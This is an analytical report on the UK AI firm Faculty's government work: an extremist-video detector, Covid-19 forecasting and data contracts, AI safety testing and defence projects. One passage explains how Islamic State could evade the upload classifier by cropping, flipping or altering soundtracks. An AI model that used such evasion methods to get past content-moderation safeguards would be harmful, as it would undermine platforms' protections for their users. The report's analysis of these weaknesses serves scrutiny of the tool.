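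A more serious problem is that false alarms may be more common for some kinds of video. Most uploads are things like music and cat videos, which are easy to tell from propaganda, but news reports from Syria are much harder to classify. Suppose that 100 uploads in a million show the Syrian war (an invented figure). If all 50 false alarms were among them, the tool would block half of that footage and still meet YouTube's standard. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, told Channel 4 that YouTube's own software had wrongly deleted his videos the year before. John Gibson of Faculty said the company had worked hard to train the model to avoid such mistakes, but did not know whether it flagged this kind of footage more often. Faculty later expressed more confidence that the tool could tell propaganda from news and prayer videos, but gave no separate error rates.

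There was also no obvious way to appeal. Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, told reporters that a small company might find reviewing mistakes too complicated and that the government should provide an independent process. The Conversation's *Online extremism UK government's Islamic State blocking tool is neat but incomplete* noted that the Home Office had not published its rules for labelling videos as propaganda. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how it had separated propaganda from other material.

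### Could Islamic State evade it, and did anyone use it?

The 94 per cent figure applied to a narrow range of videos. Gibson told Channel 4 that Faculty had deliberately concentrated on official and semi-official releases from Islamic State's media agencies, and suggested that supporters' homemade videos might not count. The tool did not cover magazines, photographs or text. Gibson acknowledged to The Independent that it also could not stop the group from posting on its own websites or on the messaging app Telegram. Charlie Winter, an extremism researcher at King's College London, thought the tool would make little difference to committed supporters but might keep the material away from people who were only curious.

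Wired reported at the time that Islamic State could easily dodge the tool. Upload filters are generally vulnerable because someone whose video is blocked can crop it, flip it or change the soundtrack and try again until a version gets through. Ian McLoughlin, a computing professor at the University of Kent, inferred from graphics shown on the BBC that the tool examined videos frame by frame (KirCCS's *Expert comment* (2018)). If it relied on frames alone, visual changes might have defeated it.

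Faculty responded that the tool also analysed speech. Drew argued that a group can easily change its graphics, but if a classifier recognises the ideology and the call to violence, the group has to change its message to avoid detection. That argument is reasonable for a video built around a speech, but weaker for one that relies on captions or images, or if the software transcribes badly. Neither Faculty nor the Home Office appears to have published results for deliberately altered videos.

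The Home Office offered the tool for free, but in April 2019 the Financial Times reported that no company had adopted it. Large platforms had little reason to because they already had their own systems. Smaller ones would have needed staff to check the flags and, as Techdirt suggested, might not have wanted to annoy their users. Amber Rudd, the Home Secretary, had refused to rule out legislation to force companies to act, but the government said it had no current plans for it.

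Faculty nevertheless presents the project as a success, because it showed technology companies that something they had called impossible could be done. Matt Collins, a senior Home Office official at the time, recalls that the companies stopped arguing about policy and wanted to know how the tool worked. Faculty also lists the progress that YouTube, Twitter and Facebook reported over the following year, but none of it shows that the tool influenced them. The Home Office acknowledged in its February 2018 announcement that many large companies had already developed such technology. Faculty's chronology is also doubtful. It says Theresa May already knew the tool worked when she demanded removal within two hours at the United Nations in 2018. She made that demand in September 2017, the same month the project began, according to The Independent. The tool may have strengthened the government's position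 in later talks, but as a product it failed to find users.

### The AI review and other open competitions

The detector brought Faculty to the attention of other departments. Angie Ma recalls senior officials recommending the company to their colleagues. Faculty won its next large contract through an open competition, which DCMS advertised on Contracts Finder (2018) on 22 November 2018. Bids closed on 19 December, and the department chose Faculty two days later.

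The review ran from January to March 2019, before Cummings entered Downing Street. DCMS commissioned it with the Government Digital Service, which promotes technology in public services, to find the best opportunities for using AI across government. The review probably also helped Faculty commercially, because it gave the company an early view of which departments might want AI and for what.

Faculty beat three other bidders to the contract for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government on the use of data and AI. The Centre wanted to know how well existing methods could find and reduce bias in software that helps make decisions, especially about loans and jobs. For the online harms contract, Faculty had to work out how companies that build safety tools could get the data they need, then test the most promising ideas with prototypes.

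Officials still had considerable discretion in open competitions. Price counted for 30 per cent of the marks in the bias competition and 20 per cent in the online harms one. The rest depended mainly on how officials rated each bidder's methods, skills and knowledge of the sector. Faculty had rivals in these competitions, and officials scored the bidders against published criteria, but without the scores one can't tell how close the results were.

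### The housing ministry's Covid-19 contract

Faculty faced no rival bids for the housing ministry's contract of April 2020, but reports differ on whether the ministry sought any. Paul, in *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty*, reported that the ministry had held a competitive round in which nobody else bid, while Privacy International reported that it had asked no other firm. The notice gives a closing date of 8 April, the day before the award, which suggests some kind of invitation to bid. However, Faculty's proposal used G-Cloud prices, and G-Cloud buyers don't normally invite fresh bids.

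In its proposal, *Supporting COVID-19 Response* (2020), Faculty offered to analyse written reports the ministry had collected on how local areas were coping, and to look for emerging public concerns on social media. It planned to supply the equivalent of 2.7 full-time staff for two weeks and 3.9 after that. Over the three months in the notice, this comes to about 240 days of work, or roughly £1,650 a day if the ministry spent the full £400,000. The proposal allowed for up to six months, which would halve the daily rate.

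In *UK government wants your credit details and more*, Coburg (2020) quoted a passage from the contract on "alternative data sources", which gave social media, utility and telecom bills, and credit rating agencies as examples. He concluded that the government would be able to match a person's credit details with their social media accounts and utility payments, and found nothing in the contract about making the data anonymous. In *Financial Times — The Covid Data Heist* (2020), the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that the ministry had redacted much of the contract, including parts about its purpose.

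The ministry replied that it urgently needed more analysts and that Faculty was helping it monitor the pandemic's effect on local communities and respond quickly. A spokesperson told Paul that the redactions concerned sensitive data held by the ministry. The explanation did not cover whether Faculty would use credit or utility records, or whether those records would identify individuals.

Coburg's conclusion goes beyond the passage he quoted, which lists possible data sources but does not describe linking them person by person. A bank or utility company could supply totals for each area, which would be enough to show where households were falling behind on their bills. The wording may also have come from Faculty's work for the business department, which started three weeks before the housing contract. That department's notice on Contracts Finder (2020) contains very similar phrases about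 "alternative data sources" and dashboards for policymakers. Even so, a contract that names such sensitive sources without limiting their use gives the public little protection.

The social media work went ahead, according to The New European's *Firm linked to Dominic Cummings wins gov coronavirus contracts*, which reported that the ministry had paid Faculty to collect and analyse UK citizens' tweets about the coronavirus. Tweets are public, but data protection law treats them as personal data when they can be traced to an individual. People who posted about the pandemic are unlikely to have expected a government contractor to collect their tweets.

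## What did Faculty do in the Covid-19 response, and what was objected to?

Faculty worked on the dashboards and models that the NHS and ministers used to follow the pandemic. It then built the Early Warning System, which forecast hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead. NHS managers praised the forecasts, but the only published figure for their accuracy comes from Faculty. Separately, Marc Warner warned Cummings around the start of March 2020 that the government's plan could be disastrous, and he helped sketch an alternative. Critics objected to the Warner brothers' attendance at SAGE, the company's access to patient records and the secrecy of its contracts.

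### The Covid-19 Data Store

When the pandemic began, different parts of the NHS held data about it in separate systems and spreadsheets, and nobody could see all of it together. On 28 March 2020, NHSX's *The power of data in a pandemic* announced a single store for the data and named the companies helping to build it.

The store took in data on calls to the NHS 111 helpline, Covid-19 test results, records of patients admitted with the virus and data from intensive care units. It also covered bed occupancy, waiting times in accident and emergency departments (A&E) and lengths of hospital stay. Some datasets reached NHS England with patients' identities attached. According to NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, its staff checked these datasets and replaced identifying details with codes before loading them.

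The data store ran on Microsoft's cloud. Palantir supplied Foundry, software that cleans datasets from different sources and links them so they can be analysed together. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, called his company the "plumbers" of the project, according to the trade magazine HSJ.

Published accounts differ on who built the dashboards, the screens of charts and figures that officials looked at. NHSX said Faculty was developing dashboards, models and simulations for decision-makers in central government. NHS England credits Palantir with the analytical dashboards and lists Faculty's staff among their users. Williams describes a dashboard that Faculty and Palantir developed together, which is probably closest to what happened. Faculty's more distinctive contribution was the modelling, since a dashboard of current bed numbers does not show how many beds a manager will need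 next week.

There were three main dashboards. The public one showed daily cases and deaths. The second showed local NHS bodies and councils the situation in their own area. The third combined hospital reports with modelling for senior officials, and only people in government and senior regional analysts and managers could open it.

HSJ credited the store with supplying the information behind almost every operational decision in the pandemic, from where to send ventilators to how to share out vaccines. This does not show how much better those decisions were than they would have been with the old spreadsheets.

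### What the work cost

Faculty did the work under its two NHSX contracts, with stated values of £930,000 and £2.33m. The Contracts Finder notice for the smaller one gives its scope as "Covid-19 and BAU" (business as usual), so the £930,000 was not for pandemic work alone. BNN Bloomberg's *U.K. Health Service Shares Patient Data With Peter Thiel's Palantir* reported that Faculty's contract also included helping to design the lab and create a national database of chest X-rays.

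The document attached to the larger contract's notice on Contracts Finder (2020) is labelled "COVID-19 DataCell", which suggests that officials wrote that contract mainly for the pandemic. If the larger contract did not replace the first one, the two together were worth £3.26m.

A third figure, "more than £1m", comes from openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech*. VAT could explain the difference, because £930,000 plus 20 per cent is £1.116m.

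Palantir charged £1 for its initial work. According to Wilding's *The state of Palantir*, Mosley later compared such offers to a magazine subscription whose first issues are free. In December 2020 Palantir won a two-year contract worth £23.5m to continue the work. Faculty charged from the start, so its early fees look high beside Palantir's, but they are a poor guide to which company cost the NHS more.

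### How the Early Warning System worked

Faculty delivered the system in July 2020 to the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a government body that assessed outbreaks, according to Computer Weekly's *NHS England deploys pilot AI tool to forecast A&E admissions*. The first wave had passed by then, so managers could not have used the system to send ventilators to hospitals during the April peak and had to rely on the dashboards and earlier models. The system's hardest test would have come the following winter.

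The fullest description is *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study that Faculty wrote for techUK, the technology trade body. Each day the system took in recent admissions at every NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals), positive tests and 111 calls. It also used Apple and Google data on how much people were moving around. These sources give different amounts of warning because people who mix more may catch the virus, then call 111 or take a test when they feel ill, and the sickest reach hospital some days later.

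The next step was to turn these inputs into a forecast for each trust. A small hospital's own figures are a poor guide because chance moves them so much. If it admits five Covid-19 patients one week and seven the next, admissions have risen by 40 per cent, but the two extra patients may mean nothing. Faculty used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the trusts together and lets each one borrow information from the others in its region. In simplified form, the estimate of growth at trust *i* is

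$$\hat g_i = w_i\, g_i + (1-w_i)\, g_r$$

where $g_i$ is the growth in the trust's own figures, $g_r$ is the growth across its region, and $w_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the amount of data the trust has. Suppose admissions in the region are growing by 10 per cent a week. With a weight of 0.2, the small hospital's estimate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10, or 16 per cent. A large trust whose admissions went from 100 to 140 might have a weight of 0.9, which gives 37 per cent. The numbers here are invented, and a real model works out the weights from how much trusts in a region tend to differ.

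Managers also needed to know how many beds these patients would fill. A standard calculation starts with the patients already in hospital, adds expected admissions and subtracts expected discharges. If a trust admits 20 patients a day and each stays ten days on average, they fill about 200 beds. If admissions then jump to 30 a day, the number of occupied beds climbs towards 300 over the next couple of weeks, so a manager who sees the jump coming has some time to open wards or postpone operations.

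Each forecast came with a range. A trust might be told to expect between 12 and 25 admissions with 80 per cent confidence, meaning that the true number should fall inside such ranges about eight times in ten. The dashboard showed how reliable earlier ranges had been and how the forecasts had changed. It also showed how much each input had influenced a forecast, so an analyst could see whether a predicted rise came from the hospital's own admissions or from local tests. An analyst who knew that a testing centre had just opened nearby could treat a rise in positive tests with more caution.

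NHS England's incident team used the forecasts to look one or two weeks ahead. Keith Willett, who directed the national response for NHS England, said this let his team discuss likely problems with local leaders in advance and agree what to do. Supply managers used the forecasts to decide where to send ventilators and oxygen. Hospitals used them to judge how many routine operations they could safely schedule. By 2022 the system was producing about 500 forecasts a day for 137 trusts, and around 1,000 people used them.

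In its case study, Faculty links the system to the fact that no hospital ran out of ventilators or oxygen, and acknowledges that managers combined the forecasts with local knowledge and other data. The case study does not show whether a hospital would have run out without the forecasts.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

No independent evaluation of the Early Warning System appears to have been published. The only public figure is in Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic*, where the company says the system was 112 per cent better at predicting admissions than "a simpler model". It does not say what the simpler model was, what period the test covered, how far ahead the system was forecasting or how it measured "better".

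The figure of 112 per cent may mean that the simpler model's errors were 2.12 times as large as Faculty's. It can't be the reduction in error, because error can't fall by more than 100 per cent. If Faculty's forecasts missed by five admissions on average, the simpler model's would have missed by 10.6, and Faculty's system would have reduced the error by 53 per cent. That would be a substantial improvement if the simpler model was a good one.

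*Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* tested methods other than Faculty's on English trusts, with forecasts for September 2020 to April 2021. All the models almost always did better than assuming that admissions would stay the same, which is a weak comparison. Models that used case numbers generally did better than those that used only past admissions. But forecasting further ahead meant predicting the cases too, and when those predictions were poor, a simple trend could do better. Faculty's three-week forecasts must have faced the same difficulty, especially when ministers changed the rules on who could meet.

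Faculty says it checked all its modelling against what later happened and showed users the results. NHS analysts could therefore judge the system better than the public could, and they kept using it. Williams's source from the early pandemic work called it "a tremendous, phenomenal bit of work" and thought Faculty's models more useful than those of larger consultancies, including Accenture. Faculty (2022) reported that it and NHS England had won an HSJ award for the system that March. These opinions are good evidence that people found the system useful, but much weaker evidence about the size of its errors. Both Faculty and the named customers also had reason to present the project well.

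### Marc Warner and the change of policy

Williams argues that Faculty's most important contribution to the pandemic response was probably Marc Warner's criticism of the original strategy, which came from his own analysis and not from the company's models. If so, the contribution was not really Faculty's. Warner's statement to the inquiry covers the government's initial strategy and Faculty's early work with the NHS in separate sections.

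Cummings told MPs in May 2021 that the government had planned to avoid a lockdown and let the population build up immunity through infection. Marc Warner told him that the plan "could easily be mad", asked whether anyone had properly tested it, and offered to start thinking about an alternative with some others. Cummings also consulted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

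According to Williams, who draws on that testimony, Cummings then brought both Warners and the prime minister's private secretary for health into Johnson's study, where the four sketched a "plan B" on a whiteboard. His dates imply this was on 13 March. Ben Warner had attended SAGE that day, according to *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2020). The next morning, he and Cummings showed Johnson a graph in which the NHS was overwhelmed under the existing plan, and proposed a lockdown instead.

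Evidence to the Covid-19 inquiry supports much of this. It includes a photograph from Saturday 14 March of Cummings beside a whiteboard in the prime minister's office, with Ben Warner next to him. According to the caption in BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, Cummings recalls that Johnson and Marc Warner were also in the room. Williams mentions only Cummings and Ben Warner as meeting Johnson that morning. He may have left Marc out, or the photograph may show a different meeting that day.

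The whiteboards match the story. According to the Saudi Gazette, one graph showed a forecast of more than 100,000 deaths in hospital corridors if the virus spread unchecked, and another showed a lockdown slowing it. On 15 March Cummings messaged Johnson that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, supported what would "NEVER be discussed as Plan B". The aim was to do whatever would stop the NHS from collapsing and buy time to expand it.

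Cummings told MPs that without Marc Warner "thousands of people would be dead". He said he would have given Warner "as close to kingly authority as the state has legally". Warner rolled his eyes when Williams reminded him of this, and said his company just tried to help its customers solve their problems.

Cummings's claim is plausible if Warner brought the lockdown forward by even a few days. On 18 March SAGE thought cases were doubling every five to seven days. At a doubling time of five days, a three-day delay means about 50% more infections when lockdown starts. According to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), the number of intensive care patients was estimated to be doubling every three to four days by 23 March. If infections were growing that fast, the same delay would have added even more.

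It is much harder to know whether Warner brought the lockdown forward. Johnson announced it nine days after seeing the graph, and by then official advice had also moved towards a lockdown. On 18 March SAGE recommended closing schools and heard that London's intensive care units could be full by early April. Such warnings might have forced a lockdown at about the same time without him. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the response was often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). This supports Warner's doubts about the original plan but does not show how much his warning changed.

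His advice was separate from his company's contract, which did not pay him to advise on a lockdown. But Faculty was already working on the NHS's pandemic data when he challenged the strategy, and he told Williams that "we could look at the data and see where things were going". The contract probably gave him a better view of the problem than most outsiders had, and he knew Cummings, so he had someone to tell.

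### The Warners at SAGE

SAGE's job was to give ministers independent scientific advice. In April 2020 the Guardian reported that Cummings and Ben Warner had attended the SAGE meeting on 23 March, the day Johnson announced the lockdown. The London Economic reported that Sir David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, said he was "shocked" that political advisers had taken part. He thought scientific advice should be free of any political bias.

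No 10 confirmed that both men had attended SAGE meetings or listened in. The government's wider defence was that officials routinely do so. According to its *SAGE explainer* (2020), about 20 officials joined each meeting and did not often speak. They attended to hear the evidence behind the advice and, where necessary, to tell the scientists what the government was doing.

This is a reasonable defence of Ben Warner's attendance, because No 10 had so little scientific expertise and an adviser learns more from hearing scientists disagree than from reading a summary. But Warner was also a special adviser who reported to Cummings, and scientists may soften an unwelcome conclusion when the prime minister's staff are listening, even if those staff say nothing. The minutes don't record who said what, so they can't show whether this happened.

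SAGE's records do not reliably show who attended either. The official list for 23 March names neither Cummings nor Ben Warner, but according to a note, SAGE did not consistently record observers and officials.

Marc Warner's attendance at the meeting on 18 March raises a different problem. *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) lists his affiliation as NHSX, but he was the chief executive of a company that NHSX was paying. According to the minutes, the meeting discussed a new NHSX data hub due early the following week, which may be why he was invited. Still, anyone who read the list when the government published it in May would have taken him for a public official. Naming his company would have disclosed his commercial interest, and he could still have contributed his expertise.

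### Access to patient data

The sharpest dispute over the Data Store was about whether its suppliers could see information about individual patients. When NHSX announced the project, it promised that all the data was anonymous. It removed that promise from its website after openDemocracy and Foxglove, a group of lawyers who campaign on technology, asked for documents about the deals. openDemocracy's *Fresh concerns over privacy and profit in NHS COVID data deals* reported the removal and linked it to the contracts, which used the term "pseudonymisation" and did not guarantee anonymity.

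Pseudonymised data has a code in place of the patient's name, but the rest of the record may stay intact. If a record shows that an 83-year-old woman from a certain village went into intensive care on a certain day, a neighbour could probably work out who she was. Data protection law therefore still treats such records as personal data, though it does not cover truly anonymous data.

NHS England replies that nothing in the store identifies individuals. It controlled the data, limited its use to Covid-19 and let only staff contracted to it or the health department see pseudonymised records. Faculty's staff also held honorary NHS contracts. BNN Bloomberg reported that Faculty had agreed to store only the data it needed for the work. Patients had not consented, but the health secretary had issued a notice under 2002 regulations that set aside the usual duty of confidence during the pandemic.

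The critics were right that the original promise of anonymity was wrong, and NHS England now says that the store holds personal data. Faculty's level of access included pseudonymised records, so its staff could see data about individual patients, but not their names. It is less clear how much of this data they used, because NHS England describes the access of five suppliers in identical words, including one that only built and supported the platform. At least one part of Faculty's work, the Early Warning System, did not need individual records. It used aggregate data, such as the number of admissions at a trust, according to ITPro's *NHS adopts predictive AI tech from controversial startup*.

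None of this is evidence that Faculty misused data or identified anyone. Phil Booth of medConfidential, which campaigns for medical confidentiality, made the more modest complaint that months into the pandemic, people still could not see how the government was using their data or what benefits this had brought.

### The late publication of the contracts

The government released the suppliers' contracts on 5 June 2020, ten weeks after it announced the Data Store and hours before openDemocracy was due to sue for them. According to Foxglove's *BREAKTHROUGH*, the original contracts let Faculty and Palantir keep intellectual property they created during the work and use the data to train their models. Either company could have built a product with NHS data and then sold it back to the NHS.

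Government lawyers accepted this but said that an amendment had since fixed the problem in Faculty's contract. The government later told openDemocracy that Faculty would surrender all its intellectual property from the project to the NHS, though legal experts consulted by openDemocracy doubted how strong the new protection was. Foxglove says the amendment came after its request for the documents and was not included in the June release. If so, the pressure to publish may have got the NHS a better deal, but officials may already have noticed the problem.

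Officials brought Faculty in by changing an existing contract because the crisis was moving quickly, and openDemocracy accepted that this was lawful. Speed is a weaker excuse for the delay in telling the public, since publishing a signed contract takes little work. The notice for the £2.33m contract first appeared on 3 September, five months after the work began and less than four weeks before it was due to end.

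### The claim that Warner used Cummings's name

A health official claimed that Marc Warner had invoked Cummings's name. If he did this to get his way with NHS staff, the complaint would be fair even if he made no threat, because some officials might have found it hard to refuse a contractor who seemed to speak for the prime minister's chief adviser.

Warner might also have mentioned Cummings simply to explain who had asked for something, since Williams reports that Downing Street enlisted Faculty to build the dashboard. Williams's source, who had worked with Warner at the time, described him as level-headed and said he treated chief executives and operational staff alike, though the source admired Faculty and was not responding to this claim. Without knowing Warner's actual words and what he was asking for, we can't tell whether he was applying pressure or passing on a request.

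## What work did Faculty do for government after Cummings left Downing Street?

Faculty's government work grew after Cummings left No 10 in November 2020, under the Conservatives and then Labour, which took office in July 2024. By one count it won nine or ten contracts a year from 2022 to 2024, up from seven in 2020. It prepared teaching materials for AI tools, assessed the safety of advanced AI models for the government and built up a defence team of about 70 people. Private customers probably still provided most of its revenue. Critics objected mainly that the company advised the government on AI while selling AI to it, and that a firm known for AI safety was working on military drones.

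### Counting the contracts

Two websites that compile public contracts, BidSonar and Consolidate, give different totals.

| Year | Contracts on BidSonar | Contracts on Consolidate | Value on Consolidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 7 | £595.2m |
| 2021 | 4 | 4 | £3.1m |
| 2022 | 9 | 8 | £1,005.9m |
| 2023 | 9 | 7 | £4.2m |
| 2024 | 10 | 7 | £15.6m |
| 2025 | 5 | 1 | £0.6m |
| 2026, to 24 November | 5 | – | – |

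Faculty can't have earned the sums for 2020 and 2022, since its turnover was still below £42m in the year to March 2025. Those sums probably include framework agreements, whose notices give the maximum that all public bodies might spend with all the listed suppliers. Consolidate's figure for 2025 is low because its list seems to stop in March of that year.

The counts are also uncertain. The Foreign Office hired Faculty in June 2022 but did not publish the notice on Contracts Finder (2023) until November 2023, so the contract could be counted in either year. One £298,630 award from October 2024 appears twice on Contracts Finder (2024), under different reference numbers. BidStats' *Faculty Science*, a page on another tracking site, counts 12 notices in a year but only ten different titles. BidSonar's figures therefore show the trend more reliably than the exact number.

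The next table lists the main awards. Most are on Contracts Finder, one is in BidStats' *Disinformation Technical Services* (2022), and others are on Find a Tender, the register for larger contracts. Find a Tender also shows that Faculty beat two other bidders in an open competition in July 2023. A purchasing system works like a framework agreement, except that new suppliers can join at any time.

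| Award | Work | Stated value | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (start of work) | Technical support on disinformation for DCMS | £1m | Unclear | BidStats |
| June 2022 | Foreign Office, purpose not stated | £635,556 | Framework | Contracts Finder |
| December 2022 | Foreign Office, purpose not stated | £982,450 | Framework | Contracts Finder |
| February 2023 | Early work on a National Biosurveillance Network | £2,793,204 | Framework | Contracts Finder |
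| September 2023 | AI safety research | £487,325 | No competition | Find a Tender |
| September 2023 | Study of generative AI in education | £349,699 | Purchasing system | Contracts Finder |
| January 2024 | AI safety research | £1,054,475 | No competition | Find a Tender |
| February 2024 | Counter-disinformation platform | £2,344,378 | Framework | Contracts Finder |
| March 2024 | Pilot of AI for medical scans | £2,034,755 | Purchasing system, three bids | Find a Tender |
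| August 2024 | Content Store for education | £3m, later £6m | Purchasing system | Contracts Finder |
| October 2024 | AI safety research | £298,630 | Purchasing system | Contracts Finder |
| August 2025 (publication) | AI trials for the environment department's "EU Reset" work | £1.5m | Unclear | BidSonar |
| September 2025 | AI infrastructure for the Home Office | £600,000, up to £6m | Purchasing system | Contracts Finder |
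| January 2026 | AI pilots for the housing ministry | £4.5m | Framework | Contracts Finder |

The housing ministry chose Faculty on 7 January 2026, the day after Accenture announced that it would buy the company. Bids had closed the previous October. The contract ran until July, so if it kept to schedule, Faculty did more than half the work as part of Accenture.

Faculty has continued to win public-sector business under Accenture. In July 2026 it gained places on three frameworks, including the latest version of G-Cloud. If BidSonar's count of five awards for 2026 includes those places, only two of the awards were for actual work.

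### The Content Store

The Department for Education first hired Faculty in September 2023 to study how schools might use generative AI. In August 2024 it gave the company a much larger contract to build the Content Store.

The department had found at events with teachers and developers that ordinary language models did not follow national standards and were not ready for schools. If a teacher asks a chatbot for a lesson on fractions, it may draw on material written for another country or age group. The Content Store was meant to collect curriculum documents and pupils' assessed work in a form that software can read. A lesson-planning tool could then find the relevant part of the curriculum and pass it to the model with the teacher's request. A marking tool could use assessed work as examples of the expected standard.

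Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’* pointed out that Faculty did not specialise in education, although the government had described the store as a project for companies that did. Faculty brought in education organisations, including ImpactEd Group and Open Education AI, to help design it. It also promised that the store would use pupils' work only if parents consented and the work was anonymised first.

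Bids closed on 8 May 2024, two months before the general election, and the department chose Faculty on 9 August. The competition therefore began under the Conservatives, and officials completed it under Labour. The original notice listed an award of £3m and an upper limit of £4.5m.

In January 2026 the department raised the total from £4.5m to £6m, citing "new high priority strategic requirements" that it said it could not have foreseen, according to Find Tender's *Content Store Contract* (2026). The 2015 regulations let a buyer add up to half of a contract's original value in such circumstances, and £1.5m is within that limit. But the department described the new work as urgent without identifying it or explaining why nobody could have foreseen it. No other company could bid for the extra £1.5m.

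### Three figures for one Home Office contract

The stated value of a contract can be misleading, as with the Home Office's contract of September 2025. Its notice on Contracts Finder (2025) gives an award of £600,000, a maximum of about £3m for the first year and a total of £6m. The £600,000 is probably the department's initial commitment, though the notice does not explain it. The £3m limits what the department can order in the first year. Spending would reach £6m only if the department has the money and chooses to extend the work, which could run until the end of August 2027.

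BidSonar records the contract at £600,000. Faculty could eventually receive £6m, or the Home Office could stop early and spend much less.

The department wanted a partner to help it build central AI infrastructure that its teams could share instead of each building their own systems. It linked the project to the prime minister's AI Action Plan and to growing demand from its staff. It announced its interest in May 2025. Bids closed on 27 August, and Faculty's contract began five days later.

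### Forecasts and scans for the NHS

NHS Gold Command, which led the health service's national response to Covid-19, used the Early Warning System every day, according to Computer Weekly's *Accenture acquires UK AI firm linked to Vote Leave campaign*. The NHS later hired Faculty to build on the system and predict what patients would need, using the same kinds of data, according to National Technology News' *AI start-up Faculty wins NHS contract*. Covid-19 test results became less useful after free mass testing ended in England in April 2022, because fewer infected people took a test that the NHS could count. Forecasts of ordinary winter pressure would also need information about other illnesses.

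NHS England bought a smaller job from Faculty cautiously, in two phases. NHS England's *Framework Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Call-Off Schedules)* (2022) gave Faculty two weeks and £8,000 to find out whether the available data could support a case for change. NHS England could then stop, or pay another £75,000 for six more weeks. Both sides signed the order on 19 January 2023, two days after the first phase was due to end, so Faculty may have done that phase before it had a signed contract.

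In March 2024 the health department chose Faculty from three bidders to pilot a platform for AI products that read medical scans. Without it, hospitals would have to connect each product to their own systems. The products were to start in "shadow mode", in which software analyses real scans but its results do not affect patients' care. Staff can then compare the results with doctors' readings before deciding whether to use the software in patients' care.

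Faculty expected to pass 52 per cent of this contract to subcontractors, mainly for an imaging platform and for technology from the Royal Surrey NHS trust. That would leave Faculty with about £980,000 of the £2.03m, according to Find Tender's *NHS AI Deployment Platform* (2024).

### Safety assessments of AI models

In 2023 the government set up a taskforce to study the risks of the most advanced AI models. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Faculty helped it assess how well these models' safeguards resist misuse.

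Officials awarded the first two contracts without competition. In September 2023 they justified the taskforce's £487,325 award by citing "a unique capability Faculty have", according to Find a Tender's *AI Safety Research Services*. They used the same legal exception for the institute's £1.05m contract the following January, saying that only Faculty could supply the services "owing to technical reasons" (Find a Tender (2024)).

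Computing reported that some people doubted this, given how often ministers praised Britain's strength in technology. The explanation is plausible for 2023, when few consultancies had tested such models. Faculty has also done this kind of testing for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to The Stack (2026). But officials did not publish what the unique capability was or how they had established that nobody else had it.

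For the third contract, in October 2024, the institute used a purchasing system and set a deadline for bids. It wanted a "significant strategic collaborator" for the team that studies models' protections. More companies may have been able to do related work by then, or the earlier claim may have been too strong. It is unclear how many companies bid.

Computer Weekly says Faculty worked for the institute under the previous Conservative government, but this third contract shows that the work continued under Labour. The three awards total £1.84m, less than a third of what the Content Store may cost.

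Faculty's work for OpenAI is evidence of its expertise but also creates a possible conflict of interest. A company that tests AI models for the government may be reluctant to criticise a paying client's models. There is no evidence that this possible conflict affected Faculty's results. The institute could reduce the risk by having its own staff repeat the most important tests.

### Defence work and the drone objection

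Coulter (2025) reported in *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* that Faculty began considering the ethics of defence work in 2019. In 2021 it hired Andrew van der Lem, a former senior official in the business department, to start a defence team. By March 2025 the team had about 70 people. Coulter described this as more than a fifth of the company's staff, though 70 of the 372 employees in Faculty's accounts would be about 19 per cent.

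One early customer was the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence. Faculty worked on six projects for it, including one on how often satellites need to send data back to Earth. Sending data less often frees scarce bandwidth but could leave commanders with old information, so a useful model has to identify when an update is worth the bandwidth. Much of the team's work involves "edge AI", which runs on the device and can keep working when the connection to a base is poor.

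Van der Lem also saw uses for language models in planning. An officer might ask how local farmers would react to a tank crossing their fields, or what would happen if troops blocked a bridge. A model can suggest possibilities a tired planner has missed, but a fluent answer about particular farmers may rest on little evidence.

Lunden (2026), in *Accenture acquires Faculty to build out its AI offence*, adds electronic warfare, threat response and office work to the list of uses. She names the defence company Leonardo and the British start-up Hadean among Faculty's partners. The value of Faculty's defence contracts does not appear to be public. The table above includes no Ministry of Defence awards, although Faculty's Digital Marketplace entry describes the company as a formal data science partner of the ministry's research laboratory.

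Faculty's partnership with Hadean caused the most controversy. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reported in January 2025 that Faculty was developing AI for military drones while testing AI for the government's safety institute. Hadean had said the two companies were working on "subject identification" and "tracking object movement". The Guardian also reported concerns about Faculty's military work and its ties to government.

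Asked about the Guardian story, van der Lem told Coulter that "lots of people got in touch and treated it as an advert". That does not answer the objection, even if it is true. Marc Warner has made a better argument, that if every technology company refused military work, the armed forces could not provide the best protection. Lunden reports that Warner became interested in defence after hearing American officials and officers worry that the West was losing its technological lead.

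Warner's argument gives a safety-minded company a reason to do some defence work, but it doesn't settle which systems the company should build. Someone who expects armies to use AI anyway may reasonably want careful people to build it. The harder issue is how much a drone may do without a person's approval. Software that identifies and follows a target can help with reconnaissance, but it can also guide a weapon. Errors matter much more when it guides a weapon, and van der Lem himself warned about false positives, where a system wrongly reports a match.

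He described two limits on the work. Faculty deals only with countries allied with Britain, and its employees can opt out of defence projects. Dozens have probably done so, by his estimate, and nobody has threatened to resign. The opt-out does not restrict what the rest of the team may build.

### The counter-disinformation platform

DCMS and later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) paid Faculty to develop a platform for analysing disinformation. DSIT's £2.34m contract of February 2024 covered further development, hosting and computing costs.

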